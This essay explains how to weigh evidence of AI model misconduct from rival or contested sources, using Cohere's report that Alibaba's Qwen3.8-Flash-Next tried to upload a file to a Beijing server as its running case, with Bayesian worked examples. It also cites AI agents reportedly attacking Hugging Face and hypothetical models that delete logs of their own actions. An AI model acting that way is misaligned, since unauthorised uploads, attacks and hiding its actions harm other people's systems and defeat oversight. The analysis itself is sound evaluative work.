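# Judging evidence of AI model misconduct that comes from a rival or contested source

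## The problem of true evidence from an interested source

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test. The test environment blocked the attempt. Constantin (2026) writes in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 and could not tell whether it was deliberate. As CNA notes in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments that might otherwise run Qwen. It therefore stands to gain if they believe the report, but the report may still be true.

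Evidence of AI model misconduct often reaches the public through interested sources. The people with the skill, hardware and motive to look for faults in a model may well work for a competitor, a rival state or the other side of a lawsuit. Their interest is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it does not change what the model did.

Model misconduct means harmful, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by an AI model, such as lying to a user or trying to get out of a test environment. Wrongdoing by the company behind the model is separate and requires different evidence. Cohere's researchers have made accusations of that kind too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere's research division, and co-authors from several universities accused LM Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, of letting Meta, Google and OpenAI test unreleased models in private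 and retract the poor scores. They counted 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4, and LM Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, as BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”* reports. This dispute is about the conduct of companies rather than chatbots, and LM Arena's submission records and policies could settle it. Judging a charge of model misconduct depends instead on the trace, which is the full record of the inputs, outputs, visible reasoning and actions in a model's run.

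Wrongdoing by a developer and by its model can overlap. If Alibaba trained Qwen to send files back to the company, both the developer and the model misbehaved. Even if the behaviour came from careless training, the upload attempt was unauthorised, and anyone running the model would want to block it.

### Interested and contested sources

An interested source gains if people believe its claim. A contested source is one whose honesty or competence the audience already disputes, whether or not it stands to gain. Unlike interest, contestedness depends on the audience. For example, people in Washington may accept an American agency as an authority while people in Beijing dispute its honesty or competence.

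Cohere is the most familiar type of interested source, a rival company, and its stake is fairly direct. In the post that described Qwen's behaviour, it also asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. A yes would remove a competitor from that market.

Rival governments also have stakes. The Indian Express describes an informal American strategy of fuelling scepticism about Chinese models. It also reports that in the week before Cohere's post, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. An American agency that reported misconduct by a DeepSeek model would be defending a policy its government had already adopted. Chinese officials have the opposite stake. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* follows the Chinese discussion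 of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. A spokesman in Beijing who cited that attack as proof that American models are dangerous would be an interested source, but he would very probably be right about what happened, since OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack.

Invented cases can illustrate the remaining kinds of source. A litigant might be a family that sues a developer and offers chat logs in which a chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself. They win damages if the court believes the logs. A critic with a cause might be a campaign group that wants to halt AI development and publishes a test in which a model deceives its operators. The group stands to gain support. An aggrieved user might be a programmer whose coding agent deleted a database, and who posts screenshots of the agent's apology but leaves out the instructions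 he gave it. A discredited individual might be a blogger who once passed off a made-up transcript as a leak and now has another one. He is still a contested source, even though he may have nothing to gain this time.

The accused also has an interest. Alibaba gains if customers disbelieve Cohere, and a developer that denies its model's misconduct deserves the same scrutiny as the competitor that alleges it. (Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the story broke.) In most such disputes both sides have a motive, so pointing out one side's does not help the reader decide which to believe.

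### Three things to doubt

An audience that distrusts a report may be doubting any of three things, and it helps to know which.

One possible doubt is whether the record is genuine, meaning that the run took place with the named model and nobody altered the log afterwards. When developers asked Cohere for more evidence, it put its raw traces and a script for repeating the test on Hugging Face.

Even a genuine record may be unrepresentative. A trace can be the one odd run among a hundred thousand, and a source that publishes only that run is offering selected evidence, which is genuine evidence chosen from a larger body because it favours one side. Cohere avoided the plainest form of this fault by giving the rate and adding that a clean re-run of the same prompt had produced a correct answer. Critics still objected to its elicitation, the prompts and settings a tester uses to draw a behaviour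 out of a model. In follow-up tests, Cohere had given Qwen the opening of a network command to complete, which critics thought steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt had come without such help.

A reader may also doubt that the record means what the source says. An upload to Beijing could be read as espionage, or as a habit from training exercises that stored their files on Alibaba's own cloud. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* describes an initial sceptic who went through the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, a hidden route for taking data out. The sceptic accepted the record but still doubted the most sinister interpretation of it, which is a coherent position.

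Whether a log is authentic, whether the behaviour it records is common, and how to interpret that behaviour are separate questions, and arguments go wrong when an answer to one is taken as an answer to another. An authentic log can record rare behaviour. Forging a log from a model that anyone can download is risky, because other people can run the model and report that they found nothing. Picking the worst run or the most sinister available interpretation is much less risky, and the source can do either without writing a false sentence. A source's interest therefore probably affects selection and interpretation most, though forgery is still possible.

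### The source's word and evidence that anyone can check

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument: a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but his character has no bearing on whether his argument is valid. The same distinction applies to reports of model misconduct. If a company announces only that its staff watched a model try to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), that is testimony, and the company's honesty, competence and motives all matter. Publishing the trace, the prompt, the settings and the exact model version gives readers something closer to an argument, with steps they can go through themselves.

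Most real reports mix the two. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model, which means that anyone with the hardware can download its parameters and run it. Other testers can therefore repeat Cohere's test without permission. But behaviour this rare may take hundreds of thousands of calls to appear again, and the reported rate is reliable only if Cohere counted properly. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so repeating a test on one also depends on the developer continuing to offer the same version.

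Even with open weights, outsiders cannot check everything about a model. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert on the many companies that cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they come from China. Some of these companies would run the models on their own machines, and have staff who know that weights alone cannot send information back to their makers. Willison himself attributes the problem to closed training data, which leaves outsiders unable to conclusively rule out that an open-weight model would add backdoors to the code it writes. Anyone can study what Qwen does, but the best records of why it does it are held by Alibaba, an interested source.

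Few readers will rent the hardware to check a claim themselves, even when they can. The rest will still rely on someone's word, but they can choose among several testers with different interests. That choice is useful because even an outlet with no stake in the matter sometimes makes mistakes when it relays a claim. The Indian Express credits Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang with the advice that companies should treat open models like any program from the internet, while IBTimes UK credits another co-founder, Aidan Gomez. Presumably one of the two outlets made a mistake.

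### Two errors and what they cost

Someone judging a report of AI model misconduct from an interested source can err by dismissing a true report or accepting a false one. Greater distrust of interested sources makes wrongful acceptance less frequent but wrongful dismissal more frequent, and only better evidence reduces both.

When a report concerns a dangerous model, dismissing it leaves the model in use. Even a very rare fault can then occur often. By Cohere's estimate, if a company's agents take 10 million actions a week, up to 100 of those actions could be upload attempts. Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model the way they can withdraw a closed one. Even a single occurrence may be unacceptable if the behaviour is an attack on other people's systems.

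Accepting a false report also harms people. Operators give up a useful model, possibly for a worse or more expensive one from the accuser. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to the platform's figure cited by CNA, so a mistaken alarm about them would disrupt a lot of work. Investigators spend time on a nonexistent fault instead of real ones. The accuser also learns that it can benefit from making accusations.

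Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *M* the harm that a precaution would prevent if the report is true, and *F* the harm it would cause if the report is false. The precaution is worth taking when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a true report would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, any probability above 10 per cent is enough to act on. If acting on a false report would do three times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the probability has to exceed 75 per cent.

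The threshold for acting therefore depends on the precaution, and one report can justify some measures but not others. Cutting a self-hosted model off from the internet causes many users little inconvenience, so even a weakly supported accusation may be reason enough to do it. Removing a product from every civilian agency of a government is much more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. High stakes lower the threshold for action but don't make the report more likely to be true, so an accuser's account of how terrible the consequences would be is not evidence for the accusation.

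### The genetic fallacy and the proper use of origins

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s, and the Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) credits it to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The blog gives the example of opposing smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. This argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found this out even if the Nazi party had never existed. A reference chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), says the mistake is to rest a conclusion solely on origin, and allows that an account of a claim's origin may be informative without settling whether the claim is true.

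A belief's bad origin is weak evidence that the belief is false. Klement explains this with an asymmetry. If a belief comes from a process that yields truths much more often than falsehoods, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, that is a good reason to accept it. But to infer that a belief is false, one needs an "anti-reliable" process, which yields falsehoods much more often than truths, and such processes are uncommon. An unreliable process is not enough. A magic eight-ball gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is still right half the time. Similarly, if a company would denounce a competitor's model whatever the facts, its word alone is not evidence that the model is harmful or that it is harmless, and the reader should go back to whatever was believable without it.

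But the eight-ball's good record depends on the questions being simple. Klement mentions an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction as a possible exception, and an accusation that names a model, a file and a server is similarly detailed. If the source made it up, it is almost certainly false. It is therefore fair to ask how likely the source is to have made it up, and the source's motives and past conduct help answer that question.

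Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The Genetic Fallacy* that a belief's origin matters less as independent evidence accumulates. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but this no longer matters because experiments have since established the structure. Where such evidence is missing, Yudkowsky thinks people should consider the source, and should distrust those with untrustworthy motives who can offer no argument beyond their own authority. He borrows the term "genetic heuristic" for this legitimate use of origins. He also warns readers to be suspicious of attacks on the origin of a belief they already dislike.

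A commenter on that essay wanted a stricter rule, which was to discount heavily whatever comes from a group that makes money by persuading people, however good its evidence looks. The commenter imagines a drug company whose scientists work honestly to rule out one side effect and never think to look for another. That danger is real, and it is a good reason to ask what an interested source has failed to look for. But applied to AI, the rule would discard too much useful evidence. It would treat a published trace with a working script the same as a rumour from the same company, and competitors are among the few organisations equipped to produce such traces.

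### The order of the steps

A person judging such a report can start with the checks that take the least effort. The first is to set the source discount, the amount by which belief in a claim should fall because of who makes it, based on the source's interest and record. The next is to ask what the source has left out and whether anyone with the opposite interest has supplied it. The person also needs to watch their own reactions, since people mark down an adversary's claims for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and the memory of past propaganda can make a true report sound false. Earlier accusations between adversaries give some idea of what kind of evidence eventually settles a dispute.

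The next step is to authenticate the record, which means showing that it is what the source says it is and that nobody has altered it. For a trace, the judge also needs to know that it is complete and came from the model named. Then someone has to reproduce the behaviour and decide what it shows. If neither side trusts the other to do this, they have to find a tester both will accept. The judge can then say which parts of the accusation stand without the accuser's word and which still depend on it.

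## How much a source's interest and record should lower belief

To set the source discount, a reader has to estimate how often the source would make the same report if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, then supplies the arithmetic. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If the prior is the probability before the evidence arrives and the posterior is the probability afterwards, then

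*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, 5 per cent of models of some type delete the logs of their own actions. A neutral tester reports this fault in 90 per cent of the models that have it and in 2 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a report is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.02, or 45. A report raises the odds that a model has the fault from 1:19 to 45:19, which is a probability of about 70 per cent.

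Now suppose the report comes from a rival company. The rival detects real faults just as well, but it also reports the fault in 20 per cent of sound models, because it picks settings that favour a bad result, interprets ambiguous logs as unfavourably as it can, or sometimes lies. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.5 and the posterior probability to about 19 per cent. If an independent tester then gets a positive result from a check with a likelihood ratio of 40, the odds rise to 180 to 19 and the probability to about 90 per cent.

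Counting cases gives the same answers. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the fault and 950 do not. The neutral tester reports 45 of the faulty models and 19 of the sound ones, so 45 of its 64 reports are true. The rival reports 45 faulty models too, but also 190 sound ones, so only 45 of its 235 reports are true.

The rival's interest cuts the weight of its report to a tenth, but the report still almost quadruples the probability of the fault. A reader who goes back to 5 per cent because a competitor would say that anyway is assuming that the rival accuses sound models as often as faulty ones. In the example, the rival would have to accuse 90 per cent of sound models, and few companies are that reckless.

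The report should lower belief below 5 per cent only if the rival is more likely to accuse a sound model than a faulty one. This is possible in unusual circumstances. For example, the rival may have trained its own model on the same data, know that any real fault is probably in both, and keep quiet about faults it shares. Without a reason like this, a reader has no grounds for treating an accusation as evidence of innocence.

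An interest can also make a tester more diligent. A neutral tester with little time might find only 30 per cent of real faults, which would give a likelihood ratio of 15 and a posterior of 44 per cent. But diligence can add little to the weight of the rival's evidence, because the probability of reporting a real fault cannot exceed 1. A source that accuses 20 per cent of sound models therefore cannot have a likelihood ratio above 5, however thoroughly it tests.

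Nobody will know whether the rival's false-report rate is 20 per cent rather than 10 or 40. The table shows the consequences of getting the rate wrong.

| Tester | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report | Probability after the check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 45 | 70% | 99% |
| Mildly biased rival | 10% | 9 | 32% | 95% |
| Rival in the example | 20% | 4.5 | 19% | 90% |
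| Strongly biased rival | 40% | 2.25 | 11% | 83% |
| Accuser who ignores the facts | 90% | 1 | 5% | 68% |

The probability after the report alone differs by a factor of three between a mildly and a strongly biased rival. After the check, it ranges from 83 to 95 per cent. Effort spent on measuring a rival's bias would therefore usually do more good if spent on arranging a check. Even without a check, a probability of 19 per cent can be enough to justify a precaution. When ignoring a true report would do nine times the harm of acting on a false one, the threshold for acting is 10 per cent.

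An independent check is weaker evidence if it shares the rival's mistakes. Suppose a bug in the rival's test script causes half of its false reports, and the independent tester runs the same script. The tester would then reproduce those errors, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 at most and would raise belief from 19 per cent to only about 32 per cent.

### Using a source's record

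A company's record usually consists of the accusations it has made and how they turned out. The share that proved false is easily confused with the false-report rate, which is the share of sound models the company accuses. In the example, 190 of the rival's 235 accusations are false, or 81 per cent, although the rival accuses only 20 per cent of sound models. Someone who uses 81 per cent as the false-report rate will calculate a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and wrongly conclude that the new accusation is almost no evidence. The 81 per cent already reflects how rare the fault is, so if the new case resembles the old ones, the posterior probability that the accusation is true is the remaining 19 per cent.

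The neutral tester also gets 19 of its 64 reports wrong. When a fault is rare, even careful testers raise a fair number of false alarms. A few past mistakes are therefore weak evidence of bias, and it is more useful to compare the source's record with that of a disinterested tester looking for the same fault.

### When the reader is unsure about the source

The rival's rate of 20 per cent is really a guess by someone who does not know its habits. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, represent this ignorance by giving the reliability of the source a probability of its own. In their model the chance of a report depends on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. The reader averages over the two possibilities for the source:

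*P*(report | fault) = *P*(report | fault, reliable) × *P*(reliable) + *P*(report | fault, unreliable) × *P*(unreliable)

The same sum for a model that did not misbehave gives the probability of a false report. Dividing the probability of a report when the model did misbehave by this number gives the likelihood ratio.

In the example, suppose the reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is as careful as the neutral tester and a 20 per cent chance that it would accuse 90 per cent of models whatever the facts. The probability of a false report is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.196, almost the same as the 20 per cent in the original example. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the rival accuses indiscriminately. If careful testers never made a false report, the probability would fall only to 0.18, and the rival's accusation would raise belief to about 21 per cent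 instead of 19.

Hahn and colleagues point out that increasingly strong evidence from a fully reliable source moves belief towards certainty, but the same evidence from a partly reliable source moves it only up to a limit. In their plot for a source with a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, belief stops short of certainty even when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion. So if a reader doubts that a rival ran a test, the rival gains little by describing a more impressive one. To raise belief past the limit, the reader needs evidence that does not come through the rival.

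This model has a single variable for reliability, which covers both honesty and competence. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) uses a network that treats trustworthiness and expertise separately, and reports two experiments in which people's ratings of expert claims broadly fitted the network's predictions. The separation matters for an interested source because its defenders often answer doubts about its honesty with proof of its competence. A rival with excellent engineers will make few honest mistakes, but their skill is not evidence that the rival is telling the truth. An incompetent tester makes mistakes in both directions and about everyone's models, whereas a dishonest company's errors should mostly favour the company. Comparing a company's reports on competitors with its reports on its own products can therefore help to distinguish incompetence from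 dishonesty.

### How an implausible report affects trust

A report is also evidence about its source. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann included this in a 2003 model. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in the model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. An improbable claim lowers the probability that the source is reliable, and a probable one raises it.

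The running example shows how large the effect can be. A careful tester would accuse about 6 models in 100, because the fault is rare, while an indiscriminate accuser would accuse 90. One accusation should therefore lower the reader's confidence that the rival is careful from 80 per cent to about 22. The independent check then raises it back to about 73. If the accusation instead proves false beyond doubt, that confidence falls to 8 per cent, and the rival's next accusation of the same kind raises belief in the fault only from 5 per cent to 5.4. The blogger whose record includes a made-up transcript is in roughly this position.

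The reader should make this adjustment only once, because the 19 per cent figure already allows for the possibility that the rival accuses everybody. Someone who trusts the source less because the accusation is implausible, and then discounts the accusation again because they now distrust the source, has counted its implausibility twice. In the example, this would wrongly reduce 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

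Collins and colleagues tested whether people revise their trust in this way. They asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim by that source. In one pair of claims, the expected one recommended plenty to drink for a bad cough and the unexpected one recommended valium. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.1 points on average, and expected ones raised them by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised trust, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too small and uncertain a change to establish an effect. A further experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants believed a neutral second claim less, by about 0.6 points, if the same person had earlier said something unexpected rather than something expected. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support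 for Bovens and Hartmann's way of revising trust. The evidence is fairly good that people use the content of claims to judge sources, but it is less certain how much an implausible claim alone lowers trust in its source.

Participants also went further than Bovens and Hartmann's model allows. When an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, endorsed a claim, people found the claim less convincing than before they knew who had made it. Their ratings fell by 0.7 points in one sample and 1.7 in another. A model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for this because it includes sources whose reports are more often false than true. But an addict has no obvious reason to recommend drinking plenty more often when it doesn't work, so his endorsement probably should not have changed their belief. Participants rated how convincing the claim was, and some may have been judging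 his advice rather than the probability that the claim was true.

### Why two readers can move apart

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each start with a 5 per cent probability that the model has the fault, and then read the rival's report. Ana thinks the rival is as careful as a neutral tester, and moves to 70 per cent. Ben thinks it would accuse anyone, and stays at 5 per cent. Chloe suspects that the rival's own model shares any real fault, which would make the rival less likely to report one. She puts the chance of this report at 30 per cent if the fault is real and 60 per cent if it isn't, so she moves down to 2.6 per cent. All three have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their assumptions about the rival are not equally good, because it has some actual rate of false reports and at least two of them are wrong about it.

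Readers who disagree about how common a fault is can also come to disagree about the source that reports it. Suppose two readers both think it 80 per cent likely that a rival is careful, but the first believes that half of all such models have the fault and the second believes that 5 per cent do. After the rival accuses a model of the fault, the first reader gives the rival a 67 per cent chance of being careful and the second gives it 22 per cent. The readers can then disagree about the rival's next accusation, even if they started with the same view of it. If the rival accuses a different model of a different fault, which both readers consider 5 per cent likely, the first moves to 13 per cent and the second to just over 6 per cent.

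Collins and colleagues think this mechanism contributes to political polarisation, and they point out that it can operate without anyone catching the source in a lie. Participants in their experiments found the unexpected claims unlikely but did not know them to be false. In computer simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model, groups of agents typically split into opposed camps. Evidence from outside the dispute counteracts this polarisation. The check with a likelihood ratio of 40 raises Ana's belief to 99 per cent, Ben's to 68 and Chloe's to 51, and a second independent check of the same strength puts all three above 97.

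### Hume on testimony to improbable events

In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argues that people trust witnesses only because experience has shown that testimony usually matches the facts. Whatever weakens that match should weaken belief, and he lists contradiction, doubtful character, an interest in what the witness affirms, and too much hesitation or vehemence. Belief should also be weaker when the reported event is unusual, because experience of the world then gives a reason to doubt the witness. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, Hume weighs the chance that the person is lying or mistaken against the chance that the event happened, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

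On the figures in the example, this comparison favours the neutral tester, with 45 true reports for every 19 false ones, and goes against the rival, with 45 true reports for every 190 false ones. The main difference from the odds calculation is that Hume writes of rejecting the less probable alternative, whereas a reader who calculates the odds still gives the rival's report a 19 per cent chance of being true and may take a precaution because of it.

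Hume's reasoning is only as good as the experience behind it. In one of his own examples, an Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume says the prince reasoned justly, since nothing in a hot country resembled it, but the accounts were true. Hume's defence is that frost was outside the prince's experience rather than contrary to it, so he needed very strong testimony. For judging reports about new technology, a more useful lesson is that living in a hot country teaches a person very little about what water does in a cold one. Someone who has never seen an AI agent work unsupervised for a day is in the prince's position when they hear that one attacked another company's computers. Their sense that the story is fantastic should not count for much, and they would do better to get their initial estimate of how likely it is from people who run such agents.

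When a source has an interest, its false reports are concentrated on the claims that benefit it, which can make those claims much less believable. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability of that number was one in a million, and the newspaper misprints perhaps one result in a hundred, yet readers are right to believe it, because a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers and would hardly ever produce this one. But if the newspaper's owner holds the ticket with that number, and there is one chance in a hundred that he would print it whatever the result, the probability that it won drops from 99 per cent to about one in ten thousand. For the same reason, precise detail in an accusation is more reassuring when it does nothing for the accuser, as with the time of a run or the name of a temporary folder, than when it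 is the damaging part.

### When the content makes the source irrelevant

In Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90 per cent and the teenager's 10. Both then give equally good, detailed technical arguments with accurate references. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist should lose nearly all of his advantage. Authority does not make up for a bad argument in the same way. If one speaker has given a good argument and another has admitted that a weak one is the best available, learning that they have the same credentials should not make their claims equally believable.

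He explains the difference by a chain of causes. If something is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who has already examined the arguments does not need the sign. In the notation of probability,

*P*(truth | argument, expert's belief) = *P*(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky grants that this never holds completely. An expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence, and judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience that the listener lacks.

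A reader of a misconduct report also sees only the record of the model's run that the source supplied, not the run itself. Collins and colleagues distinguish between a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence and a source that passes evidence on. A doctor who gets a test result from a laboratory doesn't need the laboratory's opinion of the patient, but she does need it not to have mixed up the samples. Similarly, a reader who understands the record can ignore the rival's interpretation, but still depends on the rival not to have altered the record.

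People may overlook this dependence. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 120 students rated whether an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the message relied on endorsements from sports teams and players, the watchdog's version was more persuasive. When it gave statistics, such as a 6 per cent gain in an athlete's speed over 200 metres, the difference between the sources was no longer significant. Yet the students who read the email had no other evidence that its statistics were true. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its result is a reason to be careful with accusations that include many numbers.

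A source's interest and record stop mattering for evidence the reader can get without the source. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, enters the rival's prompt and watches the model delete its logs has confirmed the prompt's effect herself, though she still relies on the rival to know how many other prompts it tried first. Yudkowsky's argument for setting the source aside assumes that the speaker has disclosed all the relevant evidence, which a source that publishes selected evidence has not done.

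If a reader studies the rival's trace and judges its likelihood ratio to be 30, she should replace the rival's 4.5 with 30 instead of multiplying the two, because the rival's report was based on the same trace. The earlier check could multiply the odds because it was a new test.

### Lies that a source will not tell

Most readers cannot rerun a test, but they may still be able to trust a biased source on some points. *Bounded Distrust* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. Alexander thinks the liberal should believe the report because, in his view, the network slants the news but does not invent shootings or fake police press conferences, and it would face a huge scandal if it did. The falsehoods a source avoids are not necessarily the most harmful ones. Alexander assumes that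 Fox helped spread the story that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which did far more damage than a false report of one shooting would.

His other examples are of sources that mislead while staying close to the literal truth. A *Washington Post* article gave the impression that Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were friends. It said Lincoln was nearly guaranteed to have read Marx regularly, because he read a newspaper that published Marx's work. Alexander thinks a conservative who knows this about the *Post* can still believe its reporting that the 2020 election was fair, because every major institution had scrutinised that question, while hardly anyone scrutinised the Lincoln article.

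A source's false-report rate differs by kind of claim. The rival might wrongly accuse 20 per cent of sound models of hiding their actions, but invent a specific command at a specific time in only 1 per cent of cases. A report of the command would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 and raise belief to 83 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the general accusation. The 83 per cent applies only to whether the command was run, and the rival may still be wrong about its purpose.

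Noticing what a source has avoided saying can also help. In Alexander's example, savvy Soviet citizens hear the government announce a good harvest, notice that it did not say "glorious", and prepare for famine. Cohere reported an attempted upload to Beijing but said that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. A company willing to say anything would have called it espionage. Cohere's restraint is a modest reason to believe what it did assert, although a shrewd accuser might hold back to seem credible.

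Alexander says it is hard for an outsider to know where the lines are. He describes his own reliance on this skill as "playing with fire" and accepts that people without it may be safer trusting nobody than trusting everybody. *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply, agrees with the core of his idea but describes the skill as difficult and often "anti-inductive", a term for patterns that break down because people have learned to rely on them. For example, if everyone believes that a certain company would never fake a log, a faked log from that company will be unusually effective.

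A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because a record includes only the lies that somebody caught. Alexander's examples are news organisations that hostile critics have watched for decades, and few AI companies or testing groups have had as much scrutiny. An outsider who asks someone better informed whether a source would lie about something also has to consider whether that person is on the source's side.

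An outsider can often judge how likely a lie is to be exposed and how much the liar would then lose. Hume similarly required that witnesses to a miracle have a reputation to lose, and that the event be so public that exposure of a lie would be unavoidable. If a lie would bring a company 1 million dollars in sales and exposure would cost it 20 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. The chance may well be higher than that when the accusation is against an open-weight model and the prompt is published, since any competent tester can try the prompt. It is much lower when an intelligence agency describes evidence that it keeps secret. This reasoning fails with people who miscalculate or who expect to benefit before the truth comes out, so it supports assuming a lower rate of false reports, but not a rate of zero.

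### Statements against the speaker's interest

The same arithmetic applies when a developer admits that its own model has the fault. Suppose that developers with a faulty model admit it only 30 per cent of the time, and that one in a thousand developers with a sound model admits to the fault by mistake. The likelihood ratio of an admission is then 300, which raises belief from 5 per cent to 94, compared with 70 after the neutral tester's report. Developers in this example report real faults much less often than the neutral tester does, but their admissions carry more weight because a company has so little reason to admit to a fault that does not exist.

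Denials are correspondingly weak evidence. Seventy per cent of developers with a faulty model deny the fault, as do practically all developers with a sound one, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 and lowers belief in the fault from 5 per cent to 3.6. OpenAI's finding that its own agents had likely carried out the attack on Hugging Face deserves far more weight than a denial from OpenAI or the same statement from a competitor would have.

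This holds only if the statement is against the speaker's interest. An AI company that describes its model as alarmingly good at breaking into computers may be warning the public, but it is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. A company may also confess to a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. If 5 per cent of developers with sound models had such a reason to claim the fault, the likelihood ratio of an admission would fall from 300 to 6, and the posterior from 94 per cent to 24 per cent.

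Admissions usually mix damaging statements with ones that help the source. A developer might announce that its model deleted logs, that this happened in only three runs, and that engineers have already fixed the problem. The first statement deserves the extra weight because the company gains nothing by making it. The other two make the company look better, so a reader should discount them like any other statement from an interested source.

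## What an interested source leaves out, and what opposing sources reveal

Selected evidence can badly mislead readers about a model even if every published trace is genuine. A rival company just has to run many tests and publish only the failures.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can choose which facts to mention. He tells the buyer that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If she thinks a diamond more likely with every such fact, a salesman with enough facts to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

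A second example in the essay uses a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If she chose those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89 per cent. If she reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6 per cent. If she names three of the heads whenever she gets at least three, the probability is 59 per cent, because even a coin that favours tails gives three or more heads in ten flips 70 per cent of the time. Her statement is true in all three cases, so the listener has to consider how she chose what to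 report.

### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose a tester has 40 tests for some fault, and each gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. If the false alarms are independent, the probability that a sound model fails at least one test is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A tester who publishes any failure will therefore accuse 87 per cent of sound models. With only five tests, the tester would still accuse 23 per cent, slightly more than the biased rival did in the earlier example. A company with careful engineers and honest logs could reach that rate by publishing whatever went wrong.

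The table is also based on the assumptions that a model with the fault fails each test 30 per cent of the time and that 5 per cent of models have the fault.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a single test chosen in advance | 6 | 24% |
| The model failed at least one of 40 tests | 1.15 | 5.7% |
| It failed exactly 2 of 40 | 0.0003 | under 0.01% |
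| It failed exactly 5 of 40 | 0.18 | 0.9% |
| It failed exactly 8 of 40 | 96 | 83% |

One published trace of a failure could come from any of these situations. If the full results showed two failures in 40 tests, the reader could practically clear the model, since a sound model fails two on average. Real tests often share prompts or scoring code, so their errors are not independent and the true figures would be less extreme. But the reader would still learn much more from the total number of tests than from another dramatic transcript.

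Selective reporting does less harm when the claim is only that something happened. A genuine trace of an upload attempt shows that the model made one, no matter how many uneventful runs the tester discarded.

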